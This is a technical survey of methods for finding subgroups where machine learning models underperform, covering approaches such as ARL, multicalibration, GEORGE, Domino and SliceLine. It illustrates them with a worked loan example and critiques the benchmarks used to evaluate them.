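
Independent replication of ARL is limited. TomFrederik's *Reproducibility Project* re-implemented ARL on the same three datasets and extended it to images, but the project's front page lists no results.

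### How well the data predict race and sex

To explain why ARL didn't help on COMPAS, Lahoti and colleagues trained a linear model to predict race and sex from the other features and the outcome. Its accuracy for race was 90% on Adult, 94% on LSAC and 61% on COMPAS, and for sex it was 84%, 58% and 78% respectively. They concluded that the groups are identifiable on Adult and LSAC, where ARL helped, but less so on COMPAS.

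These figures mean little without the share of the largest group. In the version of Adult used in *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018), 90.3% of people are white and 67.7% are men. A model would therefore get 90% accuracy for race by calling everybody white. The 84% for sex is about 16 points better than calling everybody a man, so the data carry information about sex. Lahoti and colleagues don't give the shares for LSAC and COMPAS. With two groups, the larger must have at least half the people, so the 58% for sex on LSAC is at most eight points better than a constant guess. The 94% for race on LSAC would be no better than a constant guess if 94% of the students were white.

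The explanation for COMPAS is therefore weak. NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, said in its meta-review that it was of "critical importance" to explain why race is not identifiable on COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues answered that the demographic signals are probably present in the data but too weak to predict the groups well. They also suspect that noisy arrest records play a part.

ARL can still work when group membership is hard to predict, as long as the errors are predictable. In the loan example, suppose we guess that everyone in the district 7 slice is in B and everyone else is in A. The guess is right for 920 of 1,000 people, only two percentage points better than assigning everyone to A, but the slice contains 36 of B's 40 errors. Predicting race itself well could help, but it would raise privacy concerns.

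### Boxes in place of a line

*SURE* (Chakrabarti, 2023) argues that a linear adversary works poorly when the model performs poorly on several groups that lie in different parts of the data. One line may separate any one of these groups from the majority, but the adversary has to separate them all at once. SURE instead searches for one region at a time. Each region is a *box*, meaning a range of values on each of a few features, such as an age between 25 and 45 and an income below some figure.

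To find a box, SURE divides each feature into bins and compares two fractions for each bin v: the share of all errors that fall in it, p_err(v), and the share of all correct predictions that do, p_ok(v). The bin counts as high-risk if

p_err(v) − p_ok(v) ≥ 2 · √( p_err(1 − p_err)/n_err + p_ok(1 − p_ok)/n_ok )

where n_err and n_ok are the numbers of errors and correct predictions. The right-hand side is two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. SURE merges neighbouring high-risk bins, keeps the feature with the largest total difference, and repeats the search among the people inside that range. It then raises the weight of everybody in the box, including those the classifier got right, trains for a while and looks for another box. If it finds no high-risk bin, it leaves the weights alone.

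Suppose that district 7 has 160 applicants, and that the classifier makes 42 errors on the 120 who repaid and 4 on the 40 who defaulted. The district then has 54% of the classifier's errors and 12% of its correct predictions. This difference of 42 points exceeds the threshold of about 11, so SURE would raise the weight of the whole district.

Chakrabarti tested this on artificial data with 2,500 majority points, a fifth of them with flipped labels, and small subgroups of 200 points that followed different patterns. With four subgroups, about 76% of the points in a typical box came from a single subgroup, even though most of the errors in the data were noise in the majority. ARL did best with two subgroups placed so that one line could separate both from the rest of the data, as expected from the argument.

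The evidence on real data is weaker. Chakrabarti reports higher worst-group accuracy for SURE than for ARL and Blind Pareto Fairness on Adult, LSAC and COMPAS. But the inputs included race and sex, which weren't marked as sensitive. Finding groups in that setting is a real problem, but an easier one than the lender's. On COMPAS, some of SURE's boxes were defined directly by sex or age. ARL and Blind Pareto Fairness also ran with settings chosen on the artificial data.

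The threshold of two standard errors is lenient when there are many features. A test exceeds it by chance about 2.3% of the time, so testing each of the 452 features in this version of COMPAS once would produce about ten false alarms. Chakrabarti notes that a stricter threshold could compensate, but keeps the value at two for simplicity.

### Multiaccuracy

ARL and SURE try to improve the classifier in regions they find, but neither certifies that no badly served region is left. *Multiaccuracy* is a condition that a finished model either meets or fails. It applies to a predictor f that gives each person a probability, and to a class C of test functions with values between −1 and 1. The predictor is multiaccurate if, for every c in C,

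mean of c(x) · (f(x) − y) ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. If c is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, the condition limits how far the predictions for that group can be too high on average. If c is −1 inside, it limits how far they can be too low.

The test functions use only the features, so "district 7 and repaid" no longer counts as a group and the lender has to consider the whole district. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this choice with an example about rain forecasts for two cities. The forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain every day in one city and 20% every day in the other, and it rains on eight days out of ten in the first and two out of ten in the second. The first city's mayor can complain that the forecast was far too high on the days that stayed dry, but nobody could have identified those days in advance. Likewise, some of the 42 wrongly refused applicants in the lender's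 slice may have been indistinguishable from people who defaulted.

Suppose 120 of the 160 people in district 7 repaid, but the classifier's repayment probabilities for them average 0.55, which amounts to 88 expected repayments. The predictions are too low by 0.20 on average. With c = −1 in the district, the mean over all applicants is 0.16 × 0.20 = 0.032, so the classifier fails because this exceeds the tolerance of 0.01.

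The audit can find district 7 without anyone thinking of it beforehand. Kim and colleagues take a sample of people with known outcomes, compute the gap f(x) − y for each, and train a simple model h, either a small decision tree or a form of linear regression, to predict that gap from the features. If the mean of h(x) · (f(x) − y) is above α, h has found a pattern in the gaps.

The correction uses h to adjust the predictions. In the simplest version, from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, it adds the group's average gap to each member's prediction. An applicant from district 7 whose predicted probability was 0.4 now gets 0.6, which could turn a refusal into an approval. Kim and colleagues instead multiply each prediction by e^(−ηh), with a small step size η, and rescale. They then audit again. They never need to see inside the original model or retrain it.

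The loop stops once the predictor passes the audit, and it must stop eventually because each correction lowers the error by at least a fixed amount and the error can't fall below zero. If a group makes up a share γ of the population and its predictions are off by Δ on average, then adding Δ to each of them lowers the mean squared distance from the true probabilities by γΔ². For district 7 that is 0.16 × 0.20² = 0.0064. The loop only corrects gaps larger than α, so each round lowers the squared distance by at least γα². If everybody starts with a prediction of ½, that distance is at most ¼. With γ at least 0.1 and α at 0.05, the loop stops within 1,000 rounds, leaving sampling error aside.

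### Multicalibration

Multiaccuracy only constrains averages. If every member of a group has a 50% chance of repaying, a predictor that predicts 100% for half of them and 0% for the other half is right on average, even though it makes opposite predictions for people who are equally likely to repay. *Calibration* rules out such a predictor by requiring that, among people with a predicted probability of 70%, about 70% repay, and likewise for every other value.

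Calibration within one large group isn't enough either. A lender could give everybody in a poor community the community's average repayment rate. Those predictions would be perfectly calibrated, and the members who are good risks would lose out. *Multicalibration* therefore requires calibration within every group S in the class C. For each predicted value v,

|v − mean true probability among members of S with prediction v| ≤ α

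except for a fraction α of each group. If a function in C can pick out the good risks in the poor community, the lender can no longer give them the community's average.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that an audit-and-correct loop can achieve this too, with a mean squared error at most 6α higher than the starting predictor's. They note that multicalibration doesn't help if the features can't distinguish the good risks, or if incomes in the data are low because of past discrimination.

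### Why auditing is as hard as learning

The class C can be very large. With 50 yes-or-no features, there are about 3.7 million groups defined by four conditions. The data needed for multicalibration grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but checking the groups one by one takes time proportional to their number, and in general there is no shortcut.

An auditor that could always find a simple group with an unusual approval rate could also be used to learn a simple function that predicts yes-or-no labels better than chance. Given a table of people with such labels, somebody can treat the labels as a classifier's decisions and ask the auditor for a group. If the group's approval rate is much higher than average, membership in it predicts a "yes". Conversely, an auditor can look for badly served groups by learning to predict the gaps, as Kim and colleagues do.

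The learning problem is *agnostic learning*, which means finding a good function in a class without assuming that any function in it fits perfectly. It is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple classes. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing approval rates and false positive rates is equivalent to agnostic learning, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove the same for multicalibration. Nobody should therefore expect a fast audit that is guaranteed to find every badly served group. But ordinary learning methods often succeed on real data, and where they do, they can also serve as auditors.

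Kearns and colleagues work with groups defined by protected attributes, so their auditor needs the labels that the lender lacks. They worry about what they call *fairness gerrymandering*. For example, suppose Black men, Black women, white men and white women are equal in number, and a classifier approves all the Black men and white women but no one else. It approves half of each sex and half of each race, but no Black women. On a dataset about crime in US communities, which includes 18 protected attributes, they used simple regressions as auditors and trained classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across a very large class of combinations of these attributes.

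Kim and colleagues tested the case without labels for race. They trained a model to classify faces as male or female, and audited it on 855 photographs from a collection balanced by sex and skin colour. The error rate for dark-skinned women fell from 39.8% to 12.5% after five rounds. The auditor had no labels for skin colour, but it did have labels for sex, because sex was what the model had to predict. Retraining the model's last two layers on the same photographs lowered the error rate further, to 6.8%, but that requires access to the model's internals.

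On a second collection, where only 4.9% of the faces were of Black people, the error rate for Black women fell from 20.4% to 8.2%, while the rate for men rose from 0.7% to 3.2%. Kim and colleagues prove a "do-no-harm" bound, which still allows an audited group's error rate to slightly more than triple. They call the bound very pessimistic, but the men's error rate more than quadrupled.

On Adult, as in Martinez and colleagues' experiment, the search did not single out a disadvantaged minority. The corrections, made without access to race or sex, lowered the overall error rate from 19.3% to 14.7%. The error rate fell most for white men, who were the largest group and had the most errors, from 24.9% to 18.3%. Black women's error rate, already 4.8%, fell to 4.5%.

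For images, the result also depends on how the auditor describes the data, since a simple function of raw pixels can pick out very little. Kim and colleagues described each face with a few numbers from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. After correction, the error rate for dark-skinned women was 12.5% with this description, 13.6% with the classifier's own last layer, and 17.0% with the layer before it. Kim and colleagues suggest that a network trained only to tell men from women may discard information that an auditor needs, such as skin colour.

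## Clusters of errors in a learned representation

A lender can filter its records by district, but a hospital's X-rays often have no column describing what they show. For images, text and signals such as brain recordings, researchers search an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from each example. A common choice is the output of the network's last layer before the answer, which often has several hundred numbers. These numbers serve as coordinates. Training leads the network to process similar inputs in similar ways, so their coordinates are usually close together.

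Here, a group is a set of examples that lie close together in the learned representation, and a found subset is a group with a high error rate. The closeness requirement replaces the simple rule as the way to exclude errors that have nothing in common. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, call an error slice of images a *blindspot*. A search algorithm has access only to the coordinates, so it must use closeness as a proxy for the property that members of a slice share, and closeness can be a poor proxy.

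### Hidden stratification

A class such as "collapsed lung" often contains several kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately. A model can do well on the class as a whole and badly on one of these subclasses, a problem known as *hidden stratification*. In the best-known example, a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays did substantially worse when the image showed no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) point out in *No Subclass Left Behind* that the patients without a drain are the ones who matter clinically, since the others are already being treated.

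They distinguish two causes of poor accuracy on a subclass. Some subclasses are inherently hard because they look like members of another class, and no retraining will fix that. Others are rare, so training to minimize average loss gives them little weight. In a simple mathematical model where each class has one common and one rare subclass, they prove that accuracy on the rare subclasses can fall towards zero as their share of the data does, while training that uses the subclass labels keeps accuracy close to perfect.

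### GEORGE: cluster first, then train for the worst cluster

GEORGE, a 2020 method, tries to recover the missing subclass labels. It trains an ordinary model and records the last-layer coordinates of every training example. It then reduces the coordinates, usually to one or two dimensions, and clusters each class separately, choosing the number of clusters with an automatic score of how well they separate. Standard clustering often merged small clusters into larger ones, and the small clusters tend to be the rare subclasses on which the model performs poorly. GEORGE therefore also tries a finer division and keeps the extra clusters that appear genuine. Finally, it trains a new model with Group DRO, using the clusters in place of recorded groups.

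Suppose the lender's classifier reads a letter from each applicant instead of a form, and people in district 7 write about similar things. GEORGE would cluster the letters of people who repaid separately from those of people who defaulted. If the 120 letters from district 7 repayers form a cluster, the second training run will give that cluster more weight because of its 35% error rate. But errors have little effect on how the clusters form. If the classifier represents those letters much like other repayers' letters, GEORGE may never separate them, even if the classifier gets many of them wrong.

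On Waterbirds, where most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%, while overall accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.7%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the rare subclass is blond men, GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 40.3% to 53.7%. Training with the true subclass labels raised it to 89.3%, so GEORGE achieved less than a third of the gain possible with those labels.

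On photographs of skin lesions, retraining did not really improve performance, but the clusters helped reveal where the model performed poorly. The ordinary model had an overall AUC of 0.957. Nearly half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. Without those images, the AUC was 0.922, and for benign lesions that had required a biopsy it was only 0.875. In 70% of runs, GEORGE found a cluster in which at least 77% of the images were biopsy cases, compared with under 7% in every other cluster, even though it used no biopsy labels to find the clusters.

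Low accuracy in the worst cluster can also serve as a rough warning of hidden stratification. For the ordinary Waterbirds model, accuracy in the worst cluster was 76.8%, well below the average of 97.3% but still 13 points above the accuracy in the real worst group.

### Spotlight: search for a dense region of high loss

GEORGE divides up the whole map, including the parts where the model does well. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, look only for places where it does badly. Their method moves a soft-edged ball around the map. An example with coordinates xᵢ gets the weight

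kᵢ = max(1 − τ · ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

where μ is the centre of the ball and τ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. The search chooses μ and τ to maximise the weighted mean loss

Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ, subject to Σ kᵢ ≥ S

where S is a minimum size. If the weights could be any numbers between 0 and 1, the best choice would be the S examples with the highest loss, wherever they were, and the result would be CVaR again. The ball is what makes the difference.

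The balance between closeness and error depends mostly on S. A small ball can contain just a handful of errors, while a large one includes many easy examples. After trying sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data, d'Eon and colleagues chose 2% for images and 5% for other data, because smaller sets showed no common theme and larger ones were too mixed. To find a second region, the method reduces the losses of examples in the first and searches again.

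For a model that predicts perceived gender from photographs of faces, the first five regions contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The search had no labels for age or race. For a model that sorts Amazon reviews into positive and negative, the first region consisted of reviews in Spanish. The model was trained on English and consistently classified these reviews as negative.

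Almost all the reviews with the highest individual losses were mislabelled, such as complaints with a four- or five-star rating. These reviews would have filled the worst fraction of the data, but they were scattered across the representation, so a ball could not group them together. Searching for a ball therefore has an advantage over worst-fraction training, but, as with ARL, only while the wrong labels are scattered.

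The evidence for Spotlight is mainly that people looked at the regions and recognised a theme. d'Eon and colleagues call their results on chest X-rays and a question-answering dataset "more ambiguous".

### Domino: a map with words on it

In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) changed both the representation and the method of searching it. They used a *cross-modal* embedding, which places images and text in the same space. For everyday photographs, they used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs to place each image near its own description. For X-rays and brain recordings, they trained similar networks using the accompanying medical reports.

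The search is a *mixture model*. It assumes that each example comes from one of several clusters, and that each cluster has a typical position on the map, a typical mix of right answers and a typical mix of model predictions. Fitting it means choosing the clusters that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

Here zᵢ is the position of example *i*, yᵢ is its label, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction, and *j* indexes the clusters. The exponent γ sets how much weight labels and predictions get relative to position.

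Suppose a model calls an X-ray of a collapsed lung healthy, and the X-ray's position fits cluster 1 a thousand times better than cluster 2. The two clusters are equally large and have the same mix of labels, but the model predicts "healthy" for 10% of cluster 1 and 90% of cluster 2. With γ = 1, the prediction multiplies the odds of cluster 2 by only 9, so the X-ray goes to cluster 1. With γ = 10, the factor is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, and the X-ray goes to cluster 2. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10 and advise lowering it if the clusters look incoherent. Such a high value can make sense because the position consists of up to 256 numbers, which can easily outweigh a single number about the error.

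Domino fits 25 clusters and returns those in which the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of labels. To describe a cluster, it subtracts the average position of the cluster's most common class from the average position of its members, which leaves what is distinctive about those members. It then searches thousands of candidate phrases for the one that best matches this difference.

PlaneSpot, the method of Plumb and colleagues, deals with the drowning-out problem more simply. It compresses the model's last layer to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence in the right answer as a third, and fits an ordinary mixture model to the resulting points. A weight on the third coordinate serves the same purpose as γ. PlaneSpot then ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. The district 7 cluster would score 0.35 × 42 = 14.7 and rank above a cluster of five applicants who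 were all misclassified, which would score 1 × 5 = 5.

### Planted slices

As with the high-loss examples, a high error rate in the subset a method finds proves little if the method selects for errors. A better test is to plant a slice where the model is known to fail, hide its label, and check whether the method finds the slice.

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such settings from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. Each has a dataset, a trained model and at least one planted slice where accuracy is more than 10 points lower than elsewhere. They planted three kinds:

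| Kind of slice | How they made it | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | A subclass supplies only 1–10% of its class | 202 |
| Correlated | The right answer goes with another feature, such as a chest drain, and the slice breaks the pattern | 706 |
| Noisy-label | 1–30% of the labels in a subclass are wrong | 327 |

Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. A slice counts as recovered if the precision of a found subset, meaning the share of its examples that belong to the slice, is above a threshold β. The paper gives no value for β, so the 36% is hard to interpret on its own. The detailed results use precision-at-10, the fraction of a found subset's ten best-fitting examples that belong to the planted slice. A method can therefore get a perfect score with ten correct photographs from a slice of thousands. The score also uses only the method's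 best match, so returning any number of other subsets that match nothing doesn't lower it.

A low score can be unfair because a trained model may also fail on coherent slices that nobody planted, and a method that finds one of them gets no credit. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with *synthetic models*, which are simulated predictions rather than real classifiers. For photographs, the simulated model gets 40% of cases right inside the slice and 75% outside it. Its other errors are random, so a second coherent slice is unlikely. Precision-at-10 for photographs was 0.57 with CLIP, 9 points higher than with BiT, a network trained on images alone.

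With trained models, CLIP and BiT did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own last layer by nearly 15 points. The clustering step also affected performance. When every method used the same cross-modal map, Domino's average precision on rare and noisy-label slices of photographs was 0.64, about twice that of GEORGE, the next-best method.

However, a much cruder method did better than Domino on correlated slices, which feature in more than half of the 1,235 settings. It sorts the examples by correct answer and prediction and returns the resulting groups, of which there are four for a yes-or-no task. This makes sense because if a model relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, most of the cases it misses will be in patients without a drain.

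The descriptions were right more often than might be expected with so many candidates. For photographs, the top phrase named the planted slice or gave a synonym in 35% of rare, 41% of correlated and 39% of noisy-label settings. These figures don't measure whether people can work out a slice's theme by looking at its members.

To count false alarms, a researcher needs to know every blindspot a model has, which is impossible with real photographs. Plumb and colleagues therefore made artificial images of squares, circles and other shapes, and trained models to detect squares. They gave the training images in each intended blindspot wrong labels, so the models learned to fail there. Accuracy was close to zero inside the blindspots and 99% elsewhere. They could then measure the share of blindspots that a method covers and the share of the subsets it finds that match no blindspot. They report that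 PlaneSpot was competitive with other methods and often better.

### A graph of neighbours

A ball or an oval cloud is a restrictive shape for a group. In CelebA, the CLIP coordinates of blond men vary more than those of blond people as a whole (a variance of 39.6 against 36.2), so by this measure the narrower group is the less coherent one. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* uses this to argue for a different measure. It links each example to its ten nearest neighbours, and scores a subset by how many of those links stay inside it:

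compactness(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ qᵢⱼ over i and j in S

where qᵢⱼ is 1 if *j* is one of the ten nearest neighbours of *i*, and 0 otherwise. A score of 6 means that an average member has six of its ten nearest neighbours in the subset. A long, curved group can score well as long as its members are next to one another.

The search then puts error and closeness into one sum. It gives each example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

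Σ wᵢℓᵢ + λ · Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

with a limit on the total weight. Suppose the lender wants 50 applicants. It could take 50 errors scattered over the map, each with one neighbour in the set, for a total of 50 + 50λ. Or it could take 50 applicants from one neighbourhood, 30 of them errors, each with six neighbours in the set, for 30 + 300λ. The second choice wins whenever λ is above 0.08. On the public version of the Domino benchmark, which has 886 settings, the researchers set λ to 1. They report the following precision-at-10:

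| Method | Correlated | Rare | Noisy-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Manifold compactness | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

The new method also had the highest compactness, but it is built to maximise compactness, so precision is the fairer comparison. PlaneSpot came last, in contrast to the results on artificial images, possibly because all the methods here used CLIP coordinates, whereas PlaneSpot was designed for the model's own last layer. The benchmark is also flawed, because the supplied model did better on a number of the planted slices than it did overall. The researchers therefore scored only the worst slice in each setting.

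In CelebA, the method found a set of blond people on whom the model was 33.8% accurate, compared with 76.4% for all blond people. The faces sampled from this set were all men. Spotlight found a set with lower accuracy (26.3%), but it was less compact. On chest X-rays of healthy patients, the model was 63.3% accurate on the subset the method found, compared with 91.0% overall, and the sampled images were all side views.

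### Scattered groups and discarded features

Suppose the members of group B write letters like everybody else's, so that they are spread evenly over the lender's map. Every region is then about one-tenth B and has an error rate near 8.5%, the same as the whole, so no choice of ball, cluster or neighbour graph will reveal that the error rate in B is 40%. If B occupies several separate regions instead, the methods can find it in pieces, but somebody still has to notice that the pieces belong together. GEORGE often split the skin images without a patch across clusters. A typical cluster held only 59% of them, but the merged clusters held over 97%.

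Sohoni and colleagues argue that if a model is less accurate on one subclass than on another of the same class, it can't have completely discarded the feature that distinguishes them. The model's prediction depends only on its last layer, so if the two subclasses had identical distributions there, it would be equally accurate on both. A larger gap in accuracy implies more separation between them in that layer.

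But "some separation" may only mean that one subclass has more members on the wrong side of the model's dividing line, mixed with every other kind of error. For example, the cluster that best matched blond men in the model's own last layer contained 88% of them, but they made up only 14% of that cluster, compared with 6% of all blond faces. With coordinates from BiT, which was not trained on the hair-colour task, blond men made up 93% of the cluster, and GEORGE's worst-group accuracy rose from 53.7% to 87.3%.

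The argument also applies only within a class. Suppose a classifier approves every applicant, groups A and B have identical distributions on its map, and 95% of A but 60% of B repay. The error rates are 5% and 40%, as in the loan example, but there is no gap among people who repaid or among people who defaulted. The difference comes entirely from the groups' default rates, and no clustering of the map can recover it.

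An outside embedding is not always better than the model's own features. BiT made GEORGE worse on the other datasets, where the model's features seem to have held information that BiT lacked. A model that relies on a shortcut has to represent it, which probably explains why the last layer was nearly as good as CLIP on Domino's correlated slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that an embedding trained on text and images from the web may make some underrepresented groups less likely to turn up as a slice.

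### A slice without errors

All these methods need errors to find anything, but a model can also be right for a bad reason. The group at risk may then have an excellent score until conditions change. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) shows this on Waterbirds, where the model was 92.0% accurate on waterbirds photographed on water. Mansouri cut out the birds and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Accuracy was 93.2% on other water scenes and 40.6% on land, a drop of 52.6 points with the same birds. This group came from the dataset's background labels, not from a search.

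In a separate experiment, Mansouri did search for a hidden slice, without using those labels. The search gives each photograph two scores: z, the model's score for the type of bird, and b, a CLIP-based score for how much the image resembles water rather than land. It then looks for a region of the embedding where little of z is left once b has explained what it can. In simplified form, the quantity to make small is

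min over a of the mean of p(1 − p) · (z − a·b)²

where *p* is the model's predicted probability. The region found had an accuracy of 98.8%, although the model's overall accuracy was only 76.3%. Its score on this measure was 0.005, compared with 0.013 for a random slice and 0.019 for a slice chosen for high loss. The low-score and high-loss slices had almost no members in common.

That does not make the slice a group that depends on the background. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the predicted probability p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so a region of confident predictions scores low regardless of the background. When Mansouri replaced the water-land score with a random direction, the search did about as well (0.006). The slice was also unstable, because searches on different parts of the data shared only about a quarter of their top members. Background labels checked after the search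 showed that 97% of the slice was landbirds on land, the most common combination in the dataset. Mansouri did not test the slice on new backgrounds, so it is unknown whether its accuracy would hold on them.

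## Subsets that can be stated as a rule or in words

A cluster is a list of examples, so somebody has to work out what they have in common before anyone can act on it. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company testing an object detector for a self-driving car. If the company knows that the detector misses stop signs in snow, it can collect more photographs in snowy regions or delay the launch there, but it can do neither if it knows only which images are in the cluster. If the description were wrong, the company would work on snow while the real problem remained, and retraining on the extra photographs could make the detector worse elsewhere.

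Some methods therefore use a stricter notion of a group. A subset counts only if a person can state who is in it, clearly enough for somebody else to sort new examples into members and non-members. In a table, such a statement is a short rule:

S = everyone with F₁ = v₁ and F₂ = v₂ and … and F_k = v_k

Here each F is a column, each v is a value or range in that column, and the number of conditions, *k*, is small. "Age under 25 and vocational education" is a rule with two conditions. So is "district 7 and repaid", if the lender includes the outcome as a column. Many computationally identifiable groups can't be stated this way. For example, a computer can easily evaluate a weighted sum of forty columns, but nobody could describe in words the group it defines.

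### Slice Finder

A table with 15 columns and ten values in each allows 150 rules with one condition, 10,500 with two and 455,000 with three. These rules form a *lattice*, a network in which each rule sits below the broader rules it combines. For example, "under 25 and vocational education" sits below both "under 25" and "vocational education", and covers only the people who meet both conditions.

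Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, search this lattice from the top with a tool called Slice Finder. It tries rules with one condition, then rules with two, and so on until it has found as many slices as the user wants. The mean loss in a slice must exceed the mean loss among everyone else by more than chance would explain, after a correction for the number of rules tested. The difference must also be large, as measured by the *effect size*:

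φ = √2 · (mean loss in S − mean loss in the rest) / √(variance in S + variance in the rest)

An effect size of 1 means that the mean losses of the two groups differ by one standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In a model that predicts income from census data, the mean log loss was 0.41 for men and 0.45 for people in professional occupations, but the effect size was 0.28 for men and 0.18 for professionals. The effect size was larger for men because they are compared with women, whose mean loss was 0.22, and the gap between professionals and everyone else was smaller.

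Suppose again that the lender's district 7 has 160 applicants and 46 errors in total. Its error rate is 29%, against 4.6% elsewhere, which gives an effect size of 0.68. That is well above 0.4, the threshold in several of Chung and colleagues' experiments, so Slice Finder reports "district 7". It then stops refining that rule, because it is designed to find large slices with few conditions, and so it never tests "district 7 and repaid", although the effect size there is 0.81.

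Chung and colleagues tested the search by choosing slices at random and flipping each label in them with 50% probability. The lattice search recovered these slices more accurately than a decision tree, which cannot return overlapping slices, and both did much better than clustering. The clustering method did not use the model's errors, so it was a weaker baseline than Domino or PlaneSpot would have been.

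On the unaltered census data, the largest of the top five slices was married people, with 14,065 members and an effect size of 0.58. US credit law covers marital status. Two of the other slices were people with a capital gain of exactly 3,103 (94 people) and exactly 4,386 (67 people). On a set of card transactions with anonymised columns, one slice was "V14 between −3.69 and −1.00". These rules are short and exact, but an engineer can't tell from them what is wrong, so the number of conditions is only a rough measure of how understandable a rule is.

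### SliceLine: a score for every rule

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that a search that never refines a reported rule may hide the slices with the largest errors. They give every rule a score instead, and look for the rules with the highest scores:

score = α · (mean error in S / mean error overall − 1) − (1 − α) · (n/|S| − 1)

Here *n* is the number of people in the data and |S| is the number in the slice. The first part raises the score of slices with a high error rate, the second lowers the score of small slices, and α sets the balance between them. The full dataset always scores 0.

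The error rate for "district 7 and repaid" is 0.35/0.085, or 4.12 times the average, and the full data are 1,000/120, or 8.33 times as large as the slice. With α at 0.95, the setting in most of the experiments, the score is

0.95 × 3.12 − 0.05 × 7.33 = 2.60

The whole of district 7 scores 2.00, so SliceLine ranks the narrower rule higher.

The result depends heavily on α. At 0.5, the default in the published listing of the algorithm, the district 7 rule scores −2.11. No rule can score above zero at that setting, because the score equals 0.5 × (n/|S|) × (the slice's share of all errors − 1), and the share can't exceed one. At 0.95, the penalty for small slices is weak, so a rule that covers ten applicants, eight of them misjudged, would score 3.04 and outrank district 7. SliceLine excludes such a rule with a separate minimum size, the larger of 32 people or 1% of the data.

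This minimum also makes the search feasible. Adding a condition to a rule can only remove people, so neither the number of members nor the number of errors can rise. Suppose district 3 has 100 applicants and five errors. At best, a narrower rule would keep all five errors among the minimum of 32 people, which would score −0.72. SliceLine can therefore drop every rule that combines district 3 with another condition, without looking at the applicants again. By the same arithmetic, no condition that covers seven or fewer of the lender's 85 errors can lead to a positive score. Once SliceLine has found some good rules, it also stops narrowing any rule that cannot lead to a higher score than theirs.

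Unlike Slice Finder, SliceLine is guaranteed to find the top-scoring rules, up to the number of conditions there is time to search. On the Adult census data, it searched rules with up to three conditions in 5.6 seconds. Of about 76 million possible single conditions in 192 million rows from the advertising company Criteo, only 209 covered enough rows to keep. A cluster of computers then searched combinations of up to six conditions in less than 45 minutes. On some smaller datasets with many correlated columns, the researchers had to stop at three or four conditions. *Sliceline* (De Daran, 2025) is a Python library for the method.

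The search gains speed by skipping groups below a minimum size. The minimum is one percent of the rows, which is 1.9 million in the Criteo data, so the search would miss a group of a million. The user can lower the minimum, but this made the search more than ten times slower on some datasets.

### Whether people describe slices correctly

With Domino and PlaneSpot, a person usually has to describe what the images in a cluster have in common. Earlier evaluations often treated a clear common theme as a sign of success. Johnson and colleagues instead tested whether the model performed poorly on the groups that people described.

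They trained a network to recognise objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and added no artificial errors. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took the top four slices from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot, for a total of 40. For comparison, they added 20 sets of randomly chosen errors. Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each looked at 12 of the 60 sets without knowing which method had produced them.

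For each set, the student saw up to 20 photographs with the errors marked and described one group on which the model seemed to do badly. The student then marked the photographs that fitted the description and rated how hard it had been to write. Three students worked on each set, so the study collected 180 hypotheses.

To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by their similarity to the description, then picked out up to 40 real matches by hand. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on the matches was at least 20 points lower than on a comparison sample of the same object. They checked only hypotheses with at least 15 matches, which left 136.

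| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses | Photographs that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Overall, 70 of the 136 hypotheses (51%) were correct. Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. The standard errors are about seven or eight percentage points and appear to be calculated as if every hypothesis were independent. Since three students described each set and each student described twelve sets, the real uncertainty is probably larger.

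Students found the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than the random errors. But a clear theme did not make a hypothesis more likely to be correct. For these slices, the correlation between the number of photographs that fit the description and the drop in accuracy was only 0.08. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fit, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two methods.

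Johnson and colleagues argue that this happens because the methods look for errors, so they can show a group's failures and leave out its successes. Suppose a tool shows the lender five misjudged letters, all from district 3. The theme is obvious, but if these are the only errors among the district's 100 applicants, its error rate is 5%, below the average of 8.5%. The lender can find this out only by checking the other 95 applicants.

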